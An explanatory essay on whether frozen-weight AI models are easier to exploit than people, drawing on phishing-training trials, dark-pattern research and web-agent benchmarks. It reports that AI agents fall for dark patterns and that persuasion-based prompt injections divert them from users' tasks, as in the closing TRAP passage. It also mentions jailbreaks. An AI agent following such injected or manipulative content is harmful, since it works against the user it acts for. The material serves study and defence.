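# Whether AI models with frozen weights are easier to exploit than people, who learn over a lifetime

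## What does it mean for an AI model to be frozen?

An AI model is frozen when the numbers that determine how it responds stay the same for as long as people use it. Nearly all the chatbots and AI agents now on sale work this way. A person who pays a fake parking fine on Monday, through a link in a text message, will probably look harder at a similar message on Tuesday. If an AI agent that handles someone's bills pays the same fine on Monday and receives the message again on Tuesday, in a new conversation, it is exactly as likely to pay as it was the day before, unless the system around the model has changed. That may make AI systems easier to exploit than people, but a developer can repair every copy of a model at once, which nobody can do for people.

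An AI model is frozen when its weights do not change while it is in use. A neural network consists of many simple units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on another. The weights start out random. Training feeds the network examples, measures its error, and uses a procedure called gradient descent to nudge each weight in the direction that shrinks the error. This process has stopped by deployment, when the model serves users. If θ stands for the weights and c for the text in front of the model, the network computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, p(next | c, θ). Software draws from those probabilities, so two runs on the same text can produce different outputs. But the probabilities for the same text do not change from one day to the next, because θ stays the same.

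*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The developer then gathers feedback, trains and tests a new version, and replaces the old one. Between replacements, a coding assistant can make the same mistake on a user's project even after a hundred corrections. But freezing also means that evaluators test the same model that people later use, and that users cannot tamper with it, which defends against one kind of attack. *Teaching AI to learn* (Transformer) points out that if every bit of feedback changed the weights, malicious users could easily talk a model into racism, and even well-meaning ones could wear away its earlier training.

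### Four things that can change

The weights are only one part of a deployed product.

| Part of the system | What changes it | Does the change outlast the conversation? | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training | Yes, until a new version replaces the old | The developer |
| Text in context | Each message, document or web page the model reads | No | The user, the developer, and whoever wrote the text |
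| Saved notes | The model, or software around it, writes them during use | Yes, until someone deletes them | Mostly the user |
| Filters and instructions | An edit by the developer, or by a company that builds on the model | Yes, for every user of the product | The developer or that company |

Text in a model's context can change its behavior substantially. If the bill-paying agent's user tells it that texts about parking fines are fraudulent, the agent will probably stop paying those fines for the rest of the conversation. This is called in-context learning, a change in a model's behavior caused by text in its current input, with no change to its weights. The effect ends when the conversation does. OpenAI first demonstrated in-context learning with GPT-3 in 2020. By early 2026, several models could take in one to two million tokens (word fragments) at a time, and two million tokens is roughly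 25 novels.

Saved notes, or persistent memory, get around that by storing text outside the weights and feeding it back to the model later. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* describes two such settings in ChatGPT, one for details the user has explicitly asked it to keep and another for drawing on past chats. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. A note can therefore carry a lesson from one day to the next, but only for the person whose account holds it, and other users' agents do not benefit.

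Filters and instructions apply to every user. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it sent cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, and sent flagged biology requests to Opus 5, according to Last Week in AI (2026). A developer can change this routing without changing any model's weights. It can also change a safety classifier, a smaller model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful, without changing the main model's weights.

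### What counts as an exploit

Here, an exploit is an input or strategy that reliably makes a person or system act against its own aims or those of its principal (the party it acts for). The definition needs to be broad because tricks that work on people cause harm in different places from tricks that work on models.

The victim of a scam loses money. An engineered superstimulus triggers an innate drive more strongly than anything the drive evolved to handle. Its target loses time or health, usually over years, and may well enjoy it. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The user is the attacker, the model loses nothing, and the harm falls on third parties and on the developer's aims. Prompt injection harms the user by hiding instructions in content that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to divert the agent from the user's task.

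Even a model whose weights changed during use would often have nothing to learn from after being exploited, because the harm falls on other people and the model may get no signal of it. A scam victim bears the loss and learns of it on seeing the empty account. But someone who has found a working jailbreak has every reason to keep quiet about it, and the user of a hijacked agent may find out weeks later or never.

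### The case that frozen models are easier targets

The worry about frozen weights comes down to a short argument:

1. People adapt within a lifetime. A trick that has cost someone money works less well on them the next time, and people also habituate, meaning that their response to a stimulus weakens when it repeats without consequence.
2. Frozen models do not adapt. The weights after a successful attack are the weights from before it.
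3. Attackers repeat what works.
4. So an exploit goes on paying against a model after it has stopped paying against a person, and models are more exploitable.

An example with invented numbers shows what this gets right. Suppose a trick works on a person half the time at first, and each attempt halves its chances. The expected number of successes is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which never exceeds 1 however many attempts the attacker makes. Suppose the same trick works on a model only 2% of the time, but that rate never falls. The expected number of successes after n attempts is 0.02n, which reaches 1 at the fiftieth attempt and keeps rising. The person is 25 times easier to fool on the first try, but can expect to be fooled fewer times in the long run. A constant 2% also understates the model's risk, because an attacker who notices which wording worked will reuse it.

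But the calculation assumes that the attacker keeps working on the same person, and real scammers have long lists of phone numbers. If each victim gets one call, the scammer has a 50% chance of success every time, because what one victim learns doesn't protect the next. A stranger who has never heard of the trick is in much the same position as a model at the start of a new conversation. Individual learning protects people from repeat attacks, but it helps against an attacker who keeps finding new targets only to the extent that people warn each other.

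The second premise is also true only of the weights, so it matters how much a model can learn from the text in its context. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, thinks there is a hard limit. He imagines training a language model on data with no linear algebra, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context. A person given the same textbooks would learn the subject over some weeks. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, because each pass through the fixed network starts afresh on material the network can't understand, and it couldn't understand its own notes on that material either. Nobody has run the experiment. One commenter replied that a model could write explanations suited to itself and build on them step by step, and that training could make it better at this.

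For most exploits, the dispute probably matters less than it seems to. The weights already contain the concepts in a note such as "Don't pay fines through links in text messages", so one sentence is enough to teach the lesson. Byrnes's limit, if it is real, should apply to exploits of a truly unfamiliar kind. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that researchers today largely treat continual learning, meaning learning that goes on during deployment, as a matter of managing the text in a model's context. Notes don't always work as intended, however. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay broadly hopeful about them, describes one model, Kimi K2.5, that kept bringing up a saved note where it was irrelevant.

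### The case for central repair

The rival argument starts from the fact that copies of a model are identical. Central repair is any fix a developer applies to all the copies it serves, whether by retraining the model, adding a filter, giving it new instructions or withdrawing it.

1. Every copy of a given model runs on the same weights, behind filters and instructions that the developer can edit.
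2. The developer can look for attacks across all of those copies, so one user's loss can expose a trick that threatens everyone.
3. One repair then covers every copy, including those that never met the trick. A person's lesson covers that person and whoever listens to them.
4. So a trick that comes to light stops working everywhere, and models are less exploitable than people.

The second step is the weakest, because people who successfully jailbreak a model do not report it. The third assumes that the repair works, that it blocks the next variant as well as the wording that prompted it, and that it reaches the models people are using. Anthropic tells business customers that it does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID, and that it releases updated versions under new IDs. A company that built its product on the old ID therefore keeps the old weights until it switches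 or Anthropic retires them. If a developer has released weights for download, it cannot update other people's copies.

Both arguments can be right, because one is about repeated attacks on a single target and the other is about a whole population of targets after someone has noticed an attack. Between the first successful attack and the repair, identical copies help the attacker, because whatever works on one works on all of them. The two sides disagree in large part about how long that period lasts.

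### Genes, weights and lifetimes

The question comes from a comparison between natural selection and gradient descent, which both make huge numbers of small adjustments that no designer picks one by one. Like frozen weights, human genes are fixed for life, almost entirely, but people still adapt by learning. So why should fixed weights be a handicap?

What it means for a model to be frozen depends on what its weights correspond to in a person. If they correspond to genes, then gradient descent corresponds to natural selection, deployment to a lifetime, and in-context learning and saved notes to what a person learns while alive. On this view, frozen weights are not unusual, because a person's genes stay fixed too. How easily the model can be exploited then depends on how well it adapts within its context and how much of that adaptation its notes preserve.

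Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, matches the levels differently. He pairs the genome with the programmers' code, a lifetime's learning with training, and the way an adult thinks with the trained model. A frozen model is then an adult who has stopped learning, which is a far worse position than having fixed genes. Byrnes notes that people update their knowledge constantly, even to carry on a conversation, and that without this a person would be "like an amnesiac". Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, makes a related point. Humans did not train in an ancestral environment and then deploy in the modern one, because their training never ends. At a conservative two updates a second, Pope reckons, a brain makes about 1.2 billion of them in 20 years. (Both were arguing about something else. Byrnes doubted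 that an automated search would design the first human-level AI in the way evolution designed the brain, and Pope denied that human evolution gives reason to expect a sudden leap in AI capabilities.)

A model's weights are more like what a person learns over a lifetime than like a genome. By Byrnes's figures, the human genome is less than a gigabyte, while the neocortex has more than 100 trillion synapses, though he has since cautioned that counting synapses overstates how much they store. No genome could hold a list of known scams, but a language model's weights hold a great deal of what people have written about them, which is the kind of thing a person picks up by living. Unlike a newborn, a model therefore starts out knowing about scams, but its weights then stay fixed.

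The first matching is partly right, because people have a frozen layer too. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), Byrnes imagines a demigod called Ev who designs humans 100,000 years ago and gives them a drive to eat sweet food. She comes back to find ice cream, video games and social media, all of which trigger old drives more strongly than anything in her test environment did. A lifetime of learning does not delete the drive for sweet food, but people learn to act around it or change it with a drug such as Ozempic. Learning can be enough to resist a superstimulus. Byrnes, for example, says he doesn't want to take cocaine. But the premise that people adapt seems safer for scams, where the lesson is a fact about the world, than for superstimuli, where the attacker targets a drive the person cannot unlearn.

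*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* summarizes Pope's picture of AI training as something like a single, continuous lifetime. If the learner is a developer's whole line of models, each frozen release is one moment in that lifetime, and the line keeps learning through central repair. Pope concedes that developers train each new model from scratch, so what carries over is mostly data, methods and records of past attacks. This learning is also slow. By Pope's figures, a brain updates twice a second, while new releases come weeks or months apart, with perhaps a hurried change to a filter in between.

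## How well do people learn to resist exploits over a lifetime?

People adapt to tricks, but in field experiments they adapt more slowly and less reliably than critics of frozen models assume. A person can become harder to exploit by habituating to a stimulus, learning from getting hurt, or finding out how a trick works. Each helps against some exploits but does little against others, and habituation sometimes makes a person easier to exploit.

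### Habituation

Habituation requires no understanding. Someone who moves next to a railway line stops noticing the trains after a few weeks, without deciding to. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* (Lloyd, Medina and colleagues, 2014) lists ten standard features of habituation, which researchers worked out mostly by studying reflexes. The response shrinks with repetition until it levels off, and it shrinks faster when the repetitions come close together. If the stimulus stops for a while, the response recovers at least partly. Changing the stimulus also brings back some of the response, and an unrelated new stimulus can revive the response to the old one. Habituation can also be tied to the setting where it happened, according to *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021).

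Someone designing an exploit can keep it effective for longer by leaving gaps between exposures, varying the stimulus, and making it strong. Strength matters because weak stimuli lose their effect fastest, while very intense ones may show no measurable loss.

Rewards wear off too. Laboratory animals will work to switch on a light, but they lose interest within a single session, and satiety can't explain this because they consume nothing. Food stays rewarding for much longer. Lloyd and colleagues propose that rewards lie on a continuum, with mild sensory ones wearing off quickly and biologically important ones slowly. Variety undoes this loss of interest, even with food. People who have lost interest in one food will work for a different one, and watching television during a meal makes people eat more.

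Habituation protects people best against weak, monotonous stimuli, which are unlikely to do much harm anyway. Superstimuli such as rich food and drugs are strong, and they target drives that are among the slower ones to habituate. Lloyd and colleagues also present evidence that stimulant drugs slow habituation. If so, these drugs weaken one of people's defenses against them. A video feed probably gets around habituation because it never has to show the same clip twice.

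### Tuning out warnings

Most security warnings are not followed by any harm, so people habituate to them too. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people as they looked at warnings and saw activity in the brain's visual processing centers drop sharply by the second exposure. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned participants over a five-day week and found that attention to the warnings recovered somewhat overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline.

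They then ran a field experiment to test whether people's behavior changed as well. Each weekday for three weeks, 102 students used their own Android phones to download and rank three apps from an app store they believed was unconnected to the researchers. Before each download, a screen listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that requested one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting their photos or selling their browsing data, and that they could lose course credit for reviewing too many such apps. Every student had passed a quiz on the four permissions.

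At the start, the students turned down risky apps 87% of the time. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design turned down 55%, while those who saw a warning whose appearance kept changing turned down 76%. These declines followed very little exposure, as the students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, and only about a third of those were for risky apps.

Nothing bad happened to anyone who installed a risky app, so the students may have learned that the warnings were false alarms. Vance and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that neither group came to harm, yet the group with the changing warnings kept heeding them much more often. Their reply accounts well for the 21-point gap between the groups, but not for the 11 points that the better group lost. The cause makes little difference to an attacker, because someone who has clicked through a hundred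 harmless warnings will probably click through a warning about a real threat.

Frozen weights are an advantage here, because a model's response to a warning doesn't weaken from one conversation to the next.

### Learning from getting caught

The best field evidence on whether people learn from being fooled comes from phishing, in which attackers send emails to trick people into clicking a harmful link or handing over a password. Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks.

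*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analyzes a randomized trial of phishing training at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. The trial sent 19,789 employees one fake phishing email a month for eight months. The organization randomly assigned the employees to five groups. In four of them, anyone who clicked the link saw some kind of training page. In the control group, anyone who clicked saw an ordinary "page not found" error, which gave no hint that the email was fake. The trial therefore compares people who found out that they had been fooled with people who mostly didn't.

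Training helped a little. Employees in the training groups were 9.5% less likely to fail a later test than those in the control group, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. The email's content mattered far more. A message about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of its recipients, while one about a change to the vacation policy fooled 30.8%. An attacker can therefore raise the failure rate much more by writing a better email than an employer can lower it by training staff.

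In the first month, 9.7% of employees failed. By the eighth, 56% had failed at least once, including hundreds who had passed the first seven tests. About 26% of all employees failed at least twice, so 46% of those who failed once went on to fail again. The average email fooled about 13% of its recipients. By a rough calculation, about 40% of those who failed once would have failed again if every employee had been equally likely to fall for every email and nobody had learned anything. The real figure is slightly higher because people who fail once tend to be more easily fooled than others, and whatever they learned from failing wasn't enough to offset that.

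Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, found a similar pattern at a company with more than 56,000 staff in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Over 15 months, 14,733 of them each received eight fake emails. About 32% clicked on at least one, and 31% of those clicked on another. The training seems to have backfired. The half of the sample who were shown a training page after falling for an email clicked 3,593 times in all, while the other half clicked 3,087 times. In a follow-up survey, 43% of those who remembered the training page said it had made them feel safe. That feeling may explain the extra clicks, though only 151 people completed the survey.

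The two trials differ on whether training helps slightly or hurts, but neither provides much evidence that people are reliably wiser after one mistake. One reason is that people often barely look at the lesson. In Ho and colleagues' data, more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing later than those who were shown one and didn't finish. Ho and colleagues think the exercise itself probably did some good, because people who finished a static training page saw no such benefit. But answering every question takes more patience than scrolling to the bottom of a page, so the people who finished the exercise may have been more careful to begin with.

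A training page is also a very mild punishment. Someone who has lost their savings surely takes more notice than someone who has seen a web page about phishing, but no ethical trial can test that. Still, a painful loss doesn't make people safe. Fraudsters go back to people they have already robbed, often posing as a lawyer or an agency that can recover the lost money for a fee. Stronger workplace training has also had disappointing results. Ho and colleagues describe an earlier study of employees who had failed five or more phishing tests in two years. Their employer made them take an intensive course, but they still failed more often than their colleagues in the next five tests.

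Many victims also never find out they were fooled, so they can't learn from it any more than a model with frozen weights can. Lain and colleagues looked at employees who did more than click, for example by typing a password into the fake site, and who saw no training page afterwards. Only 6% of them reported the email straight away. Some of the others may have been too embarrassed to report it, but most had probably noticed nothing.

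### Knowing how the trick works

People can also learn about a trick without falling for it, and this is the main way they learn about scams. One warning can be enough. Someone who has been told that the tax office never asks for payment in gift cards can hang up on the first caller who claims to be from the tax office and asks for them.

Knowing about a trick doesn't always stop it from working. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length end in arrowheads, which point outward on one line and inward on the other. The line with the inward-pointing heads looks longer, even to someone who has measured both. Knowing the lengths lets that person say the lines are equal, but only when they remember to use that knowledge and have time to.

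Something similar seems to happen with dark patterns, interface designs that steer users into choices they did not intend. In *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it*, Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues (2021) surveyed 406 people in the UK. They showed each person ten screens based on real websites and apps, nine of which contained a dark pattern, and asked them to spot anything that might influence their behavior. They then explained each design and asked people how likely it was to work on them, on a scale from −2 to 2.

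| Design | Share who identified it correctly | Average rating of its influence |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel page claiming high demand and few rooms left | 84% | 0.39 |
| Button that shames the user for declining ("No thanks, I like wearing lame clothes") | 71% | −0.85 |
| Next episode that plays automatically | 49% | 0.72 |
| File-sharing site that makes users accept its terms and cookies together | 14% | 0.36 |

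The hotel page was the easiest of the nine designs to spot, but respondents still rated it among the most influential. Across the whole survey, people who were more aware of online manipulation in general did not expect to resist it any better. Respondents who spotted more of the specific designs did rate them as less influential, but the link was weak. Each additional design they spotted was associated with a drop of about 0.6 points in a total influence score that could range from −18 to 18.

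These are people's guesses about themselves, and Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues did not observe what anyone clicked. The guesses may well be too optimistic, because the respondents worried much more about other people being manipulated than about themselves. Knowledge also helps more against some designs than others. The shaming button loses much of its force once a person recognizes the tactic. Autoplay offers something the viewer partly wants, and the viewer still wants it after understanding how autoplay works. Knowledge is useless against the file-sharing site's design, because even a person who understands it perfectly has to accept the terms or go without the service.

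### How long a lesson lasts

Lessons about manipulation fade much as other memories do. Ho and colleagues review earlier studies in which people did better on security quizzes right after training. In some, the improvement was gone after four or five months, and in another, after one month. At UC San Diego Health, all employees had to take a yearly security course. Those who had finished it in the past month were just as likely to fall for a fake email as those who were more than a year out of date.

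*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people on psychological inoculation, which means warning people about a form of manipulation and showing them a weakened example so that they recognize it later. In the first experiment, people read a short text about attempts to cast doubt on the scientific consensus on climate change. Some of them then saw a misleading petition of that kind, either immediately or after a delay. The text's effect was 0.74 standard deviations immediately, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days.

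A game that taught six misinformation techniques by having players use them had an equally strong effect at first, 0.78. After nine days the effect had fallen to 0.24, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. A short video about emotionally manipulative language had a smaller initial effect, 0.30, but kept 78% of it after 29 days. In general, the effects faded fastest at first.

Maertens and colleagues also tested what keeps the protection going. How well people remembered the lesson was the best predictor of how well they resisted. A second video that went over the content again, nine days after the first, kept the effect at its full original size. A video that only reminded people that misinformation was a threat did not improve their memory of the lesson or raise their motivation to resist. So telling people to be careful seems to achieve less than reminding them what to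 look for. (All of this concerns how people rate posts and claims in a survey, and it may not carry over to emails that arrive in the middle of a busy day.)

When lessons fade, a repeated trick can also be expected to work more often. In the earlier invented example, the trick's chance of success started at one half and halved with every attempt, so the attacker could expect at most one success in total. If each attempt lowers the chance by only a tenth of its current value, the limit rises to five. If the lesson wears off between attempts, there may be no limit. An attacker who waits long enough each time starts again from close to one half, so successes accumulate at a steady rate, as they do against a frozen model.

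### What people learn from each other

The evidence so far suggests that people learn poorly, but most of it concerns people learning alone, and groups do considerably better. Lain and colleagues also gave employees a button in their email program for reporting suspicious messages to the IT department. Over the 15 months, 4,260 participants used it at least once, and the rate of reporting did not fall. About 10% of the reports on a fake email came within five minutes of its arrival, and 30 to 40% within half an hour.

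From these rates, Lain and colleagues estimate that if a phisher targeted 100 people at a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 of them would report the email, and the first report would very probably come within five minutes. This is an extrapolation, because the study sent its fake emails at random times and never in one burst. But employees also caught real attacks. In the last five months of the study, they reported emails from 252 large phishing campaigns, totaling 28,830 emails, that had got past the company's filters.

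Most of this protection came from people the email hadn't fooled. Victims rarely reported anything, as the 6% figure shows, but participants sent in more than 11,000 reports of the fake emails, more than twice the number of times anyone fell for one. So a group can learn about an attack even if nobody falls for it. Unlike copies of a single model, people vary in what they notice, and even the vacation-policy email at UC San Diego Health failed to fool just over two-thirds of its recipients.

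But a report protects colleagues only if someone acts on it. At the company, an automated system sorted the reports and left the IT department with only one or two a day to check by hand. People at home have no such button for reporting a phone scam, and warnings have to spread through family, banks and the news. These warnings usually give people explicit knowledge, which fades unless someone repeats it and helps less against designs like autoplay.

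The company's most effective defense against the fake emails was a short warning above them, which didn't require employees to learn anything. In Lain and colleagues' study, employees who received the warnings clicked 1,427 times, compared with 3,964 times in a group of about the same size that saw no warning. But the company put these warnings only on its own fake emails, so they were never false alarms. A real filter makes mistakes, and people may heed its warnings less once they get used to seeing them and having nothing happen, as Vance and colleagues' students did.

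### When lifetime learning works

People learn to resist an exploit when they meet it often, when it hurts them quickly and visibly, and when it looks much the same each time. Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues cite a study in which people were better at identifying dark patterns that were common and frustrating, and hardly noticed attempts at manipulation when the interface was attractive. Messages such as "only 2 rooms left" nearly meet all three conditions. According to one observer they cite, travel websites have used these messages so heavily that consumers now ignore them on other kinds of site too. But the learning is incomplete, since their own respondents still expected the hotel page to influence them.

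People get many phishing emails, but those who click often don't see the harm, and the attacker can change the story every time. Someone who has learned to distrust messages about their password has learned little about messages on vacation policy. In house purchase fraud, a criminal poses as the buyer's lawyer and sends new bank details. The harm to the victim is immediate and severe, but most people buy a house only a few times, so they have to learn about this fraud from someone else beforehand.

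People have trouble learning to resist superstimuli such as junk food and video feeds, even though they encounter them every day and recognize them easily. The pleasure is immediate but the harm builds up over years, so people mostly learn from any one exposure that it was enjoyable.

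## Do the same tricks fool AI agents more often than people?

Several research teams have tested people and AI agents on the same manipulative websites, and their results conflict. In the largest test, dark patterns worked on agents about twice as often as on people. Another test used several of the same models but showed no reliable difference. People did about equally well in both tests, so the results differ in how easily agents were fooled.

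### A test that found a large gap

For *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) built 700 web tasks, each containing a dark pattern. They generated the websites for 600 tasks and saved copies of real sites for the other 100. In a typical task, the user wants a bouquet for under $30 and the shop has already ticked premium shipping. Every pattern is avoidable. Six agents attempted the tasks, as did 200 people who did not know the study was about dark patterns.

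On the generated sites, the patterns worked on people 31% of the time and on agents 60% to 79% of the time, depending on the agent. On the real sites, they worked on people 33% of the time and on agents 55% to 71%. The generated tasks also had a control version without the dark pattern, in which every agent completed at least 98.7% of the tasks and none took the action that the pattern was meant to produce. The agents could use the sites, so the patterns caused the failures.

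| Type of pattern | What it does | Worked on people | Worked on agents (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Adds products or costs without asking | 54.5% | 50.0–86.2% |
| Urgency | Claims that time or stock is running out | 22.7% | 50.0–87.5% |
| Misdirection | Uses wording or layout to hide the better option | 23.3% | 47.4–65.6% |
| Social proof | Claims that other people like or buy something | 17.7% | 60.0–94.1% |
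| Obstruction | Makes the user's preferred action harder | 44.0% | 85.7–100% |
| Forced action | Seems to require an unwanted step | 33.8% | 45.5–72.2% |

The gap between agents and people is widest for social proof, which people mostly ignored. It is narrowest for sneaking, where people also did badly and the best agent, built on OpenAI's o3, slightly outperformed them.

Cuvin and colleagues also found that larger models and models that reasoned more were easier to fool. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the patterns' success rate rose from about 40% for the smallest model to 74% for the largest. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose from about 38% to 71% when the researchers raised the limit on reasoning before acting from 256 tokens to 16,384. For o3, more reasoning made little difference. In one task, the agent had to find the best air fryer, and a pop-up urged it to buy a particular one. With the lower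 limit, Gemini dismissed the pop-up as marketing and bought a different air fryer. With the higher limit, it closed the pop-up but later reasoned that the ad could be "a clue that it's a worthwhile product", and bought the advertised one.

Part of this trend probably reflects how often weaker models fail for other reasons, such as getting lost before they reach the trick. The smallest Qwen model reached the user's goal in only 12% of tasks and fell for the pattern in at most 44%, so in at least 44% of tasks it did neither. The same is true of Gemini with the small allowance. *Don't Click That* (Zhang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case, a small model that was deceived in only 4% of tasks but completed only 9.5%.

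Warnings only partly protected the agents. When Cuvin and colleagues added descriptions and examples of the dark patterns to four agents' instructions and told the agents to avoid them, the patterns' average success rate fell from 75% to 63%. Telling the agents which type of pattern was on the site and how to deal with it lowered the rate to 46%, still well above the rate for people, who had no warning. This more specific warning also depends on identifying the pattern reliably, and the models that the team tried as detectors missed it in 27% to 37% of tasks. Recognizing a trick wasn't always enough either, as one agent worked out that a privacy question was a deceptive double negative but still gave the wrong answer.

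### A test that found almost none

*SusBench* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to insert dark patterns into the live websites of 55 shops, restaurants, travel companies and other businesses as people or agents browsed them. The benchmark has 313 tasks and nine types of dark pattern. Of the 29 people who took part, 25 believed that the patterns came from the websites themselves.

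People avoided 67.5% of the patterns and the five agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%, with no statistically significant difference overall. People and agents also found the same patterns hard. Both usually resisted shaming messages and fake social proof but mostly failed to uncover hidden information or untick preselected options.

Turning these figures into failure rates makes the conflict with Cuvin and colleagues plain:

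| | Failure rate in Cuvin and colleagues (generated sites) | Failure rate in Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 31.0% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6% | 36.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3% | 34.0% or 37.6%, depending on the software around it |
| GPT-4o | 78.5% | 36.3% (a version adapted for computer use) |

The models are largely the same, so the difference must come mostly from the tasks or the software that connects a model to the browser.

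The difference in tasks probably matters most. Obstruction, the most effective type in Cuvin and colleagues' test, has no direct counterpart among Guo and colleagues' nine types. Patterns with the same name also differ. Fake social proof worked on agents at least 60% of the time in Cuvin and colleagues' test and at most 7.4% of the time in Guo and colleagues' test. In the latter, the message might promote a free trial that the user never asked for, so the agent can decline and continue its task. But if the user has asked for the best air fryer, a claim that one air fryer is popular is relevant to the choice, and an agent with little other information may treat it as evidence.

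An experiment on product choice supports this explanation. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models and 30 people to choose between two similar products, one of which sometimes carried an extra line such as "This product is a best seller!" The line made people 9.9 percentage points more likely to choose that product. The effect on models ranged from −4 to 37 points, and for nine of the 17 it was smaller than the effect on people. But when the researchers gave both products the same price and rating, a version of the test that people did not take, the effect on GPT-5 rose from 13 points to 53. How much a message sways an agent can therefore depend on what else the agent knows about the products.

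An agent's software also affects how often it is fooled. In Guo and colleagues' test, agents that saw only screenshots avoided 66% of pop-up ads, while agents that also received the page's underlying code avoided at least 93%. The screenshot-only agents did better with ads disguised as ordinary buttons, probably because the other agents' software sometimes cut off the small "Advertisement" label.

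Guo and colleagues' test is also too small to rule out a modest gap. For example, all five agents did worse than people on preselected options, but each had only about 30 attempts, so the differences could be chance. The human participants were mostly young, well educated and used to shopping online. Guo and colleagues cite research that found older and less educated people more susceptible, so the agents may have been matching people who are harder to fool than average.

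### Failing for different reasons

AI agents and people can fail at similar rates but have different weaknesses. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites with one dark pattern each and tested six agents on them. They then had 22 people do half of the tasks alone and supervise an agent on the other half.

Agents often avoided a pattern without noticing it, for instance by choosing the first reasonably priced product. When they did notice one, they often did nothing if fixing it took an extra step. Two agents saw that a box for sharing the user's data was already ticked and left it ticked. In another task, one of them saw a duplicate item in the cart and went on to checkout anyway. Among people working alone, 70% noticed the extra item and removed it. People more often failed out of habit. Several skimmed the page for anything that stood out, and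 some created an account they didn't need because websites often ask for one.

Supervision combined some strengths of people and agents. People watched recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent, and could stop it if they disagreed with what it did. Supervisors avoided the pattern more often than people working alone in ten tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. The largest gain was on preselected options, where avoidance rose from 33% to 80%. But only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person can account for the smaller differences.

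Part of the gain came from caution, because people often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, whether or not they had spotted a trick. Supervision also caused new problems. People tended to look only at the product or tab the agent had chosen, and they reported noticing fewer dark patterns than when they worked alone. Eight said they missed some of the agent's actions because they were switching between its written plan and what it was doing.

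### Newer models

Models released in 2026 resist some forms of manipulation much better. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) simulated nine online marketplaces that steer shoppers without stating anything false, for example by listing sponsored products first or showing some costs late. In each task, exactly one product best met the user's criteria. Across five model families, agents bought that product 78.6% of the time without the steering and 17.3% of the time with it.

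On the general retail site, with steering on and little reasoning, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 hardly ever bought the best product. GPT-5.5 bought it 12% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 52%. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 90%.

Here, more reasoning made agents harder to manipulate, the opposite of what Cuvin and colleagues found. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that both results can be right. The study tested six newer models in a simulated grocery shop adapted from an experiment on people. More reasoning made the agents less likely to accept a preselected default but more likely to follow social influence. Reasoning may help an agent notice something it would otherwise miss, but also give it more opportunity to convince itself that a claim is true, as Gemini did with the air fryer.

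Even the stronger models have serious weaknesses. Li and colleagues also made a harder version of the retail site, with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 90% of attempts without steering, but in none of 50 attempts with steering, because it always stopped on the first page. Its success rate with steering rose to 80% when new software around the model made it write down the user's criteria first and gave it a tool to check its choice before paying. Similar advice in the prompt raised the rate to only 13%. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (Shi, Fang and Chen, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 resisted pop-ups and banners well but kept paying inflated totals, even when instructed to check the sum.

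These results don't establish whether newer agents now do better than people. Li and colleagues tested no people, and few shoppers would look through 88 pages either. They also measured how often an agent buys the best product, which is a stricter test than whether it falls for one particular trick, so their rates can't be compared directly with the earlier ones.

### Tricks made for machines

Designers developed dark patterns to trick people, but attackers can also design tricks for agents. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* tested prompt injections that used persuasion techniques. Across six models, the injections diverted agents from their tasks 25% of the time on average. Mentioning the user's specific task could make an injection up to six times as successful.

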